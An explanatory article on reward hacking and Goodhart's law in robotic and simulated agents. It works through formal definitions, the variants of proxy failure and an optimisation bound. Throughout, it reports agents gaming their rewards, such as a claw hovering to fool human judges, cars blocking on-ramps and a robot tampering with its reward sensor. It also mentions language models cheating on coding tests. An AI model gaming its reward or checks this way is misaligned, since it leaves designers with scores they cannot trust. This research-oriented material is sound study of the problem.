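# Goodhart's law and reward hacking in embodied AI agents, and why reward failures are hard to find by search

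## Rewards, policies and proxies in embodied agents

Reward hacking happens when a trained AI system earns a high score without doing the job its designers wanted the score to measure. It is closely tied to Goodhart's law, an old remark about economic policy, roughly that a statistic stops being a reliable guide once someone bases policy on it. Several early examples came from embodied agents, which sense and act through a physical or simulated body.

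In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a simulated robot claw to grasp a ball, but they had no formula for a good grasp. Instead, people watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked closer to the goal, and the claw trained on those choices. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which made it look as if it held the ball, and the human judges accepted this. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the case and the remedy, which was to draw thick white lines in the scene so that people could judge depth. The report is an anecdote with an animation and no numbers, so readers can't tell from it how often training ended this way. The failure arose because training maximised a prediction of human approval, and people based their approval on an image that carried too little information about depth.

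### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual loop. At each time step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and sends back an action aₜ, such as a set of motor torques. Traditionally, the environment then returns a reward rₜ, which is a single number. The policy, written π, is the rule that maps observations to actions, and is now usually a neural network. A rollout is one run of the policy in its environment. Training repeatedly collects rollouts, adds up their rewards, and adjusts the network so that the actions that led to more reward become more likely.

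What training maximises is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Christiano and colleagues set it to 0.995 for their simulated robots. A reward 200 steps ahead then has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and 200 steps cover 5 to 20 seconds of movement in their simulations. A reward a minute ahead has 5% of the weight or less. Few people care twenty times less about a collision because it is a minute away, so discounting is already a small departure from what designers want.

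There is a second way to write the return, and it is the more useful one for thinking about reward failures. Let s be the state, the full situation of robot and surroundings. Textbooks often blur this with the observation; Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the letter s for either. For a robot the two come apart. The claw's distance from the ball was part of the state and hard to read off the picture. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted:

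μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

Now take the expected reward at step t, which is the sum over all states and actions of their probability at that step times their reward R(s, a). Multiply by γᵗ, add up over all t, and swap the order of the two sums. The result is

J(π) = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a)

where J(π) is the policy's expected return and the sum runs over all pairs of state and action (for continuous movements it becomes an integral). In words, return equals occupancy measure times reward. The policy enters only through where it spends its time, and the reward only as a price on each place. In a task without a fixed end, the weights in μ always add up to 1/(1 − γ), so a policy that spends more time in one place must spend less in another.

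Suppose that γ is 0.9 in the claw example, so the weights add up to 10. A grasping policy takes three steps to reach the ball and then holds it indefinitely, which puts a weight of 2.71 on reaching and 7.29 on holding. A hovering policy takes one step to get in front of the camera, which puts a weight of 1 on moving and 9 on hovering. If every step that looks like a grasp earns one point, grasping returns 7.29 and hovering returns 9. If only a real grasp earns the point, grasping still returns 7.29 and hovering returns 0. Hovering earns more under the first reward because the judges can't tell it from grasping and it starts earning points sooner, even though they never prefer a hover to a grasp.

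### Why designers use proxies

The second scoring rule in that example is the true reward, R, which scores what the designers want. The first is a proxy reward, R̃, which a computer can calculate and which training maximises in place of R. In these terms, reward hacking is behaviour that raises R̃ but scores poorly on R, though later formal definitions are stricter. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title as the term for the same thing, and places the fault in the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. An algorithm that finds the hover is working well, since its job is to maximise R̃.

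R is hard to train on directly, as in Christiano and colleagues' example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and no sensor measures cleanliness directly. A camera can count the crumbs in view, but it is worse at detecting a sticky patch or crumbs that the robot has swept onto the floor behind it. Better sensors would fix part of this, but nobody has written down everything a clean table involves, including that the wine glass should still be standing and that the robot should not wipe the table with the tablecloth. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers seldom leave out such details on purpose and usually just never thought of them.

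In practice designers use one of four stand-ins, or several at once.

The oldest kind of reward is a hand-written formula. OpenAI published one to make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, do a backflip. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with height, joint effort and, slightly, backward drift. It has no term for completing a turn or landing. The formula took two hours to write and produced backflips, but OpenAI described them as less elegant than those of a policy learned from about 900 human comparisons. Those comparisons took a person less than an hour.

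Those comparisons are human ratings, the second kind of stand-in. People can often recognise a good backflip even if they can't define one, but they can rate only what they see. The standard simulated robot tasks penalise large motor torques. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty from their versions because viewers can't see torque in a video. A policy trained on such ratings therefore gets no direct signal about how much torque its motors use.

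Rating is also slow, so designers add a third stand-in, the learned reward model. This is a network that scores behaviour, often from camera images and, for many robots, a written instruction. In the 2017 work, people compared clips one to two seconds long, the network learned scores that explained their choices, and the policy trained on those scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. In its post on the project, DeepMind (2017) put the share of behaviour that a person had to review at around 0.1%. The claw therefore had two proxies, because the network stood in for the judges and the judges' view of a video stood in for a grasp.

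The fourth stand-in replaces the physical world and keeps the reward unchanged. Designers train the policy in a simulator with hand-programmed physics or in a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of actions. Even if the reward formula is flawless, the return can be wrong because it includes rewards for states that the real robot would never have reached. In the identity above, this error is in μ, whereas a bad reward model causes an error in R.

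Different kinds of reward can be combined. For example, *ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, translates preferences that people state in ordinary language into reward code before training starts.

Many current robots run on vision-language-action models, which are policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input and output movements. Developers usually train these models first to imitate recorded demonstrations. If they then use reinforcement learning, they need a reward for every task that a user could describe in an instruction, which gives them a reason to use learned reward models.

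### Goodhart's law

In 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart and colleagues at the Bank of England estimated how much money people in Britain hold at given incomes and interest rates, and found a fairly stable relation. The Bank was deciding how to control the money supply, and it used this finding as one argument for dropping its direct limits on lending, because if the relation held, interest rates would be enough to keep money growth in check. It dropped the limits in 1971, and over the next two years the broad money supply grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated.

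Goodhart blames much of the breakdown on the change of regime. Banks, newly free to compete, bid so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back. That raised broad money without the spending that used to go with it. The equation for a narrower measure of money kept working. Other countries had similar trouble in those years, and Goodhart noticed that the worst breakdown almost always hit the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

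Goodhart stated his law as a joke at a conference in Sydney in 1975. *Goodhart's law* (2018), his own account, reposted on a central banking blog, gives the wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He calls it a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The version most people know comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

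Goodhart's sentence is about a relation between two quantities, such as money and spending, that tends to break down under pressure. Strathern's is about a single measure, which stops being good when it becomes a target. Goodhart's 1975 form fits reinforcement learning better, because the relation between R̃ and R is what breaks, even though it may have held well enough across all the behaviour the designers had seen. It also allows for different degrees of optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training pushes a policy towards a higher proxy reward. A proxy that is useful under light pressure may fail under heavy pressure. Early in its training, the claw probably did get closer to a grasp whenever it looked closer to one, a stage that Strathern's version doesn't account for.

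Neither wording explains why the relation breaks, but later writers have distinguished four variants of the law by mechanism. In the British monetary case, banks and borrowers adapted for their own reasons. The claw has no such reasons, and the ball does not react to the choice of reward. The claw's behaviour changes because the training algorithm, which the designers built and ran, searches for a higher score.

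### What a body adds

Much of the recent evidence on reward hacking is about language models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) mentions the claw among the early examples but mostly covers models that cheat on coding tasks and benchmarks. Some of this evidence also applies to robots, because returns are calculated the same way, but having a body changes the problem in several ways.

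A robot's movements are continuous. An arm with seven joints that takes 20 commands a second needs 1,400 real numbers for a ten-second rollout. No designer can list everything such a policy might do, and a shift of a few millimetres can turn a grasp into a near miss that gets the same score. Contact adds to the difficulty because forces change abruptly when a finger meets a surface. Simulators only approximate this change, and a policy may come to depend on the approximation error. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a wrong assumption about how the world works, rather than just a software bug, and that designers make such assumptions about the real world too.

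A robot carries its cameras or moves in front of them, so any reward computed from images depends partly on where the robot positions itself. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers commonly assume an agent's actions cannot affect the specification of its task. The researchers accept this assumption for an agent in a sealed simulator but reject it for one in the physical world, where the agent might reach the computer that holds the reward function. The claw is hard to place in that division because it ran in a simulator and altered neither the reward model nor anyone's preferences, yet it obstructed the judges' view.

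Finally, mistakes in the physical world can do lasting damage, such as a cracked gearbox or an injured bystander, whereas a simulator resets after each fall. The backflip policy trained on about 70 hours of experience in a simulation that ran much faster than real time. On hardware, a machine would have spent those 70 hours throwing itself backwards, badly at first. This is a good reason to train in simulation, even though the simulator is one more proxy, and to look for failures before they occur. OpenAI's team drew its white lines after the claw had already learned to hover, which did no harm in a simulator. For a robot in a kitchen or a vehicle on a road, one would want to know earlier how optimisation produces such unintended behaviour and how to find it before the robot learns it.

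## Four ways a proxy fails under selection

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relation between a proxy and the true goal can break. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for measurement error. In the extremal variant, selection pushes behaviour into a region where the relation no longer holds. In the causal variant, the optimiser's intervention breaks the relation. In the adversarial variant, another party with different goals breaks it.

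In their basic model of optimisation, the designer keeps only the behaviours whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and a higher threshold means more optimisation pressure. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a policy gradually, but the threshold model is simple enough to work through with numbers.

### Regressional failure

Suppose an engineer trains 1,000 grasping policies and scores each one on a few trials with a real arm. Some policies get easy objects and others get hard ones, so every score depends on both skill and luck. Let R be a policy's true score, X the error and R̃ = R + X the measured score. Suppose R and X are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

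If a policy scores 4, how good should the engineer expect it to be? R and X have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each contributes half, and the expected true score is 2. In general,

E[R | R̃ = m] = m · Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(X))

More trials per policy shrink Var(X). With an error variance of 0.25, a measured 4 implies an expected true score of 3.2.

Of the 1,000 policies, the one with the highest measured score has an expected measured score of about 4.6 and an expected true score of about 2.3. An engineer who could see R directly would find a policy with a true score of about 3.2. The noise therefore lowers the true score of the chosen policy and makes that policy look twice as good as it is, but picking the policy with the highest measured score is still the right choice. In this model, selecting from more policies never lowers the winner's expected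 true score, which rises to about 3.1 with 100,000 policies.

An engineer can recognise regressional failure by running the trials again. Luck in the new trials averages zero, so the winner's score drops from 4.6 towards 2.3. In the other three variants, the inflated score has a lasting cause, so a rerun gives roughly the same score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional failure as the easiest variant to overcome, because the engineer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to discount each score.

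Some evidence from language models suggests that this is more than a toy model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a much larger one, which stood in for the true reward. The gains from optimisation closely matched those from picking among independent normal draws using noisy feedback. When data is the bottleneck, the gain grows as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises it by only about 40%.

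### Extremal failure

A proxy can also fail without any noise. Suppose a walking robot's reward is its speed s in metres per second, while its true score is s − 0.1s², because falls and wear grow faster than speed does. Designers who have only seen it walk at 1 m/s or slower find the two scores within 0.1 of each other, and could reasonably reward speed alone. But the true score peaks at 5 m/s and falls back to zero at 10 m/s.

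In what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, the relation between proxy and goal is the same everywhere, but the designers used too simple a model of it. The relation can also change beyond some boundary, which they call a change in regime. They give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit. A robot's force sensor that tops out at 20 newtons has the same fault, since it gives the same reading for a firm grip and a crushing one.

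In an extremal failure, the proxy and the true score agree over the familiar range and separate beyond it. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate. More data on slow walking would hardly help the designers here, but one careful trial at 8 m/s would show the gap, with a true score of 1.6 against a proxy of 8.

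### Causal failure

Causal failures can happen at ordinary scores. Suppose a robot has to push an item across a table to a target, and its reward depends on how close the item ends up. Closeness tracked pushing in the demonstrations because someone pushed the item every time, but the robot gets the item close by moving the table instead. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, cites a case of this kind, along with a robot that flipped a block when it should have lifted it.

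The correlation in the demonstrations was real, but it came from a particular chain of causes, and the robot reached the score in a different way. This variant can be distinguished from the others because the proxy and true score agree when one only observes ordinary behaviour, even at high scores, but disagree once a policy can act on the proxy directly. Bolting the table to the floor would restore the correlation, but it would not fix a lucky score or the wear on a fast walker.

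Rewards for intermediate steps carry a similar risk. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose proxy slightly rewards a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. The policy with the highest average proxy reward can then be to stay in that state. For example, suppose a robot earns 1 point per second for holding a block over a shelf. Placing the block earns 100 points but starts a 200-second reset. Placing averages at most half a point per second, so the highest-scoring policy is to hold the block forever.

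### Adversarial failure

The adversarial variant needs a second party who knows which proxy is being used and exploits it. Suppose a warehouse uses robots from two suppliers and gives more work to whichever fleet moves more boxes per hour. One supplier learns this and programs its robots to claim the light boxes. Boxes per hour may have been a good guide to the better fleet before then, but it no longer is.

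The supplier's robots may well exploit extremes or side routes too, so their behaviour can look like any of the other variants. Unlike them, this failure depends on what the supplier knows and wants. If the warehouse kept its measure secret, or if the supplier gained nothing from extra work, the measure would still track the warehouse's goal. A robot alone in a simulator has no such party, unless the trained policy itself counts as one.

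### Why the tail of the error matters

Regressional failure looked mild because normally distributed errors are rarely very large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask what happens when very large errors are more common. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Power laws have heavy tails, while normal distributions have light ones.

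A rollout with a measured score of 40 could have a true score of 20 and an error of 20, or a true score of 0 and an error of 40. If the true score and the error are independent standard normal variables, the logarithm of their joint probability density is (20² + 20²)/2 = 400 below its peak in the first case and 40²/2 = 800 below in the second. The even split is vastly more likely, so a very high score still indicates good behaviour. If the error is heavy-tailed, one enormous error is more likely than a large error combined with excellent behaviour, so the behaviour behind the score is probably ordinary.

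Kwa and colleagues prove two results for errors that are independent of the true score. If the error's tail is light enough and the true score has no upper limit, the expected true score grows without limit as the proxy cut-off rises. If the error's tail is heavy and the true score's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected true score falls back to the average for unselected behaviour, even as the proxy keeps rising. They call this second case catastrophic Goodhart, and they prove a related result for training that penalises departures from a base policy.

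In a physics simulator, heavy-tailed error could come from a contact bug. Simulators advance in small time steps. If a fast-moving foot is inside the floor at the end of a time step, the software may push it out with an unrealistically large force, which launches the robot across the scene. A reward for speed then gives the robot thousands of points for a simulation error.

Suppose the normal model also includes a bug that affects one rollout in 10,000, regardless of quality, and adds anywhere from thousands to millions to its proxy score. Among 100 rollouts, the one with the highest proxy score is usually free of the bug and has an expected true score of about 1.8. Among 100,000 rollouts, the bug affects about ten, and the one it inflates most is selected. Its expected true score is 0, compared with 3.1 if there were no bug. This assumes that the bug is unrelated to quality, but a robot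 that triggers a bug by slamming its foot into the floor is probably walking worse than average, which would put the expected true score below 0.

A computer can't store an unlimited reward, so reward errors in a simulator can't be truly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. They suggest capping the reward as one remedy. If the reward counted speed only up to 5 m/s, a run that exploited the bug would receive no more reward than a good run. But a cap causes problems where extremes matter. In their example, a trading program would have no incentive to avoid huge losses. If the collision penalty were capped, a robot could receive no larger penalty for crushing a hand than for a hard knock.

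El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give a rule of thumb for how selectively one can safely choose candidates when the proxy's error follows a power law. A correlation of 0.99 between the proxy and the goal is high enough to choose the top 14% of candidates, but choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Training that searches through millions of rollouts is far more selective than choosing the top 1%.

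Light tails are not enough on their own, because the error may depend on the true score. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true scores are standard normal. Behaviours between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and the scoring of all others is exact. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet raising the cut-off from 1 to 3 lowers the expected true score from about 0.74 to about 0.34, since most very high scores now belong to lucky mediocre behaviours. (They give the limit for ever higher cut-offs as 0. It works out at 1, the top edge of the noisy band, but in either case the gains run out.)

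Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany low true scores. In this case, the true score falls to its minimum as the proxy rises, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. So to predict how selecting on the proxy will affect the true score, one needs to know how the error and the true score are related, as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

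Kwa and colleagues also examined two language reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. Yet earlier experiments on language models had found that true performance fell under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because error and quality were not independent. Their measurements are weak evidence about physics simulators, where extreme values have other sources.

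### Features the reward leaves out

Such dependence often arises when a reward omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several features that people value and a robot whose reward covers only some of them. More of any feature is always better, but the features compete for limited resources.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content, but the same formulas work for a kitchen robot. Suppose the four features are clean surfaces, speed, care with glassware and low motor wear, and none can go below zero. The true score is their sum, and resources limit the sum of their squares to 100. The reward counts only cleanliness and speed. At the start these two stand at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8 each, for a true score of 17.6. As training shifts resources towards the rewarded features, the true score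 climbs to 20, with every feature at 5, so designers who checked at that point would see an improvement. The true score then falls to 14.1, with cleanliness and speed at 7.1 each and nothing left for glassware or motors.

In this example the damage stops when the omitted features reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. The reward must stay fixed, and the robot must optimise it fully. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which typically holds when each feature has diminishing returns. At least one omitted feature must also be able to fall far enough. Under these assumptions, optimising any reward that omits a feature eventually drives the true score below any given level, whatever algorithm is used.

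These are strong assumptions. Real training stops at some point, and some omitted features don't compete with the rewarded ones. For example, a robot gains nothing by scratching a wall that is out of its way. But many features that designers forget do compete, because being careful takes time, and a bystander's safety can fall very far. The theorem also suggests that if the robot could hold every omitted feature at its starting level, gains in the reward would be real gains. It would also help for people to keep revising the reward, provided the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast they respond.

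Economists had studied the same problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker who divides attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. In their examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and writing, and factory workers on piece rates neglect their machines. Paying more for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others, so the best contract can be a fixed wage.

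*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws the parallel to reward design, arguing that a complete reward, like a complete contract, is impossible or impractical to write. The parallel breaks down for the fixed wage, because a person on a fixed wage still does some work, but a policy with a constant reward has nothing to learn from. Another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's ideas, restricting what the worker may do when performance is hard to measure, carries over better. For example, a hard limit on gripping force protects the glassware without anyone having to decide how large the penalty for breaking it should be.

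Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI agents. They argue that an agent with limited resources will put too little effort into any dimension of quality that its evaluation misses. They add that the dimensions grow in number as an agent gains tools, because pairs of tools can interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and evaluation budgets seldom grow as fast as the number of pairs. The argument is theoretical and has no robot experiments to support it, though a robot that can grasp, pour and wipe plausibly has the same problem.

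### Overlap between the variants

Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their variants often occur together, as with the robot claw that hovered in front of a camera. The failure was causal, because the claw produced the image of a grasp without grasping anything. It may also have been extremal, if the reward model had seen few clips from that position. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category includes cases where a regulator rewards an agent for a metric and the agent games it. That would cover the claw, and nearly all reward hacking, if a trained policy counts as an agent with goals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial" only for policies that actively manipulate the proxy, and describes the language models in its experiments as too weak to do that.

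The variants are hard to tell apart in a trained robot, partly because the scheme separates selection from intervention and a trained robot involves both. Training selects among policies, and each policy intervenes in the world whenever it moves. Performance curves don't separate the variants either. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, causal failure would look much like regressional failure in its experiments, for instance if a reward model favoured long answers merely because informative answers tend to be long.

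*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a post on an earlier version of the scheme, argues that the adversarial category is too broad and that the regressional one isn't Goodhart's law at all. The second objection has some merit because, in the normal model, each extra point of measured score brings the same half point of true score at every level, so the relationship between them doesn't collapse. The post also notes that some variants are defined statistically while the adversarial one refers to agents, which makes it hard to show that the list is complete or free of overlaps.

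Other authors classify these failures differently. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, sorts them by whether the designer's causal picture has a wrong link, a wrong formula for a link or a wrong estimate of the noise. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort them by what the policy exploits, and put tricks with camera angles in the same group as tampering with software tests.

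Manheim and Garrabrant's version remains useful because each variant implies a different remedy. Rerunning trials exposes luck, testing beyond the familiar range exposes an extremal gap, and blocking a side route exposes a causal one. If an exploit fits two variants, two remedies may work. Treating every failure as noise is a more serious mistake. With the hovering claw, averaging over more trials would only have given an engineer a more precise measure of how much it looked like a grasp.

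## What counts as reward hacking, and what limits on optimisation can guarantee

The four variants describe how a proxy and the true reward diverge, but not how far they must diverge before the result counts as reward hacking, or whether any limit on training can rule it out. The hovering claw's failure is obvious without a definition. But a robot that clears six plates out of ten and breaks none could be reward hacking, following a weak policy or succeeding, depending on what we compare it with.

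### A proxy that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition of reward hacking. It applies to a proxy reward, a true reward and a set of policies. The proxy is hackable if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return. It is unhackable if no switch within the set can do this.

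In their example, a household robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the owner values each clean room at one point. A proxy reward that keeps those values for the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable. Whenever it ranks one choice above another, the higher-ranked choice includes at least one more rewarded room, which makes up for the kitchen if only the other choice includes it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would get one point from the first and two from the second.

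The proxy that omits the kitchen is safe only if the robot makes a definite choice about each room. Suppose the robot can also clean only the attic, on a random half of days. This policy earns 0.5 a day under the proxy, while cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0. The owner gets 0.5 a day from the first policy and 1 from the second, so the proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. Once the set includes every stochastic policy, meaning every policy that may pick its actions at random, a proxy is unhackable in only two cases. Either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. (Their abstract mentions only the second case.)

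A policy's return is its occupancy measure times the reward, so return is linear in the occupancy measure. Each reward therefore defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and a policy's return is its position along that direction. Stochastic policies fill a solid region of this space. Unless the proxy and the true reward point in the same direction, a small step from any point inside the region can increase the proxy return while decreasing the true return. Both ends of the step are policies, so the pair of rewards is hackable. This still holds if we consider only policies that come close to maximising the proxy, because they fill a solid region too.

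The result changes for a finite set of policies because there are gaps between them. For any true reward and any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. Gradually turning the true reward's direction towards that of a reward that ranks the policies differently produces such a proxy. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so the reward at the first tie gives them equal value without reversing the order of any pair.

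The 1,000 grasping policies in the earlier example are such a set, provided the engineer only picks one and does no further training. This helps little in practice, because finding the safe proxy requires knowing how the true reward ranks the policies, and a neural network's weights can vary continuously, so training one isn't a choice from a short list.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. It counts good behaviour that the proxy undervalues as well as bad behaviour that the proxy overvalues. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change and get no reward for it, which makes its reward hackable, but training is very unlikely to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues add that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues more sharply that nobody can infer from a pair's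 hackability whether the trained policy will do good or harm, or how much. The theorem is a good reason to distrust unlimited optimisation of any practical proxy, but it can't be used to judge a particular robot.

### A definition with a baseline

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that designers picture some ordinary behaviour, represented by a base policy, and choose a score that tracks their goal under that behaviour. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

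One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. When the autonomous cars drive roughly as people do, commutes are shorter when average speed is higher. When trained to maximise average speed, the autonomous cars learn to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic then flows freely and average speed rises, while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

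This definition sets a lower bar for a proxy than the earlier one, so a designer may be able to meet it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts it and proves that the corrected proxy its method produces is not hackable in this sense.

The two definitions differ, for example, when a designer gets a sign wrong and the robot trains on the exact negative of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues' definition makes this pair hackable, because the two rewards rank any two policies in opposite orders unless they score them equally. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition it isn't reward hacking, because the rewards have a correlation of −1, so the one used in training was never a reasonable proxy. The second answer fits ordinary usage better, because a hacked proxy looks fine on ordinary behaviour, while a few scored rollouts would reveal the wrong sign.

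The robot that clears six plates and breaks none is harder to classify. Skalse and colleagues' definition doesn't apply to it, because that definition classifies pairs of rewards, not single policies. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on the base policy. The robot is an improvement if the base policy clears four plates, but it has hacked its reward if the base policy is a skilled human operator who clears nine by remote control.

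Marklund and colleagues object to this freedom of choice and to the lack of a scale, since a policy just below the base policy gets the same label as one far below it. They propose two fixed reference points. The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, roughly what would remain if the benefits of human effort disappeared. Performance is η-catastrophic if it has fallen at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. In their small grid example the two values are about 7.8 and 0, so a policy worth 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline. The scale makes sense, though the orthogonal value of a real kitchen would be very hard to calculate.

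Read literally, Laidlaw and colleagues' definition can count a robot that fails to learn anything as reward hacking. Suppose a robot is trained to optimise a proxy but only waves its arm about. Its true return is below the base policy's, so it meets the definition. It shouldn't, because its proxy return is low as well. Marklund and colleagues restate the definition to require that the policy score higher than the base policy on the proxy and lower on the true reward. This excludes the arm-waving robot but still includes the hovering claw, with grasping as the base policy.

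### Tampering, misgeneralisation and failure to learn

Other failures can look like reward hacking to an observer. We can compare them using a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns a point for every piece of rubbish it drops in a bin, as counted by a light beam across the opening.

If the robot tips the bin over and puts the same rubbish back, it is hacking its reward. The counter works correctly, but the formula rewards behaviour that nobody wants.

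If the robot waves its gripper through the beam, it is tampering with the reward by corrupting the process that produces the signal. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary between it and other cases imprecise. If the state includes what the gripper does to the beam, a reward function could in principle penalise the waving, so failing to do so is another omission by the designers. The distinction still matters to an engineer because shielding the sensor would stop the waving but not the tipping.

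Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is right. Suppose the bin stood beside the door in every training kitchen, and the robot learned to take rubbish to the door instead of to the bin. In a kitchen with the bin under the sink, it competently carries the rubbish to the door and drops it on the floor. This would earn no reward, so the robot isn't exploiting a fault in the reward. It learned the wrong goal because both goals led to the same place in training. More varied training kitchens would probably fix this, but they wouldn't stop a robot from tipping over the bin to exploit a faulty reward.

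In plain optimisation failure, the robot never learns to pick anything up and scores badly even in the training kitchen. The remedy is better training, but that may reveal a hackable reward, because a robot too clumsy to lift rubbish is also too clumsy to exploit the reward by refilling a bin. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often settles on policies well short of the best, and that better optimisation often changes behaviour in unexpected ways.

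### A guarantee from staying close to the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition also leads to a guarantee. If the proxy is reliable in the states the base policy visits, a new policy that visits mostly the same states should be safe to some extent, which their theorem quantifies.

First, rescale the occupancy measures so that their weights add up to 1, which turns a return into an average reward per step. Then rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the base policy's behaviour. Call the rescaled proxy Z̃ and the rescaled true reward Z. Their correlation is ρ, so the proxy splits into two parts:

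Z̃ = ρZ + E

The first part lies along the true reward. The rest, E, is uncorrelated with Z on the base policy's behaviour, where it has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². Now average both sides over the behaviour of a new policy π. Since the base policy averages 0 on everything, these averages are gains over the base policy:

proxy gain = ρ · (true gain) + (average of E under π)

The danger is in the last term. A policy can raise its proxy score by spending more time where E is high, which has nothing to do with the designers' goal. How far it can raise E depends on how far it moves its time away from where the base policy spent it. The chi-squared divergence measures that shift:

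χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_base)² / μ_base

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products can't exceed the product of the two root sums of squares. Here it caps the average of E at √(1 − ρ²) · √χ². Putting the cap into the previous equation and solving for the true gain gives the bound:

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

Suppose the correlation is 0.8, so √(1 − ρ²) is 0.6, and training has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. With a divergence of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. With a divergence of 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. The bound reaches zero at a divergence of about 2.8.

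Suppose the new policy spends all its time on one part of what the base policy did, and the base policy spent a share p of its time on that part. The divergence is then 1/p − 1, which is 1 if p is a half and 4 if p is a fifth. If the base policy spent only one step in a thousand on that part, the divergence is 999, and the proxy would have to rise by 19 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

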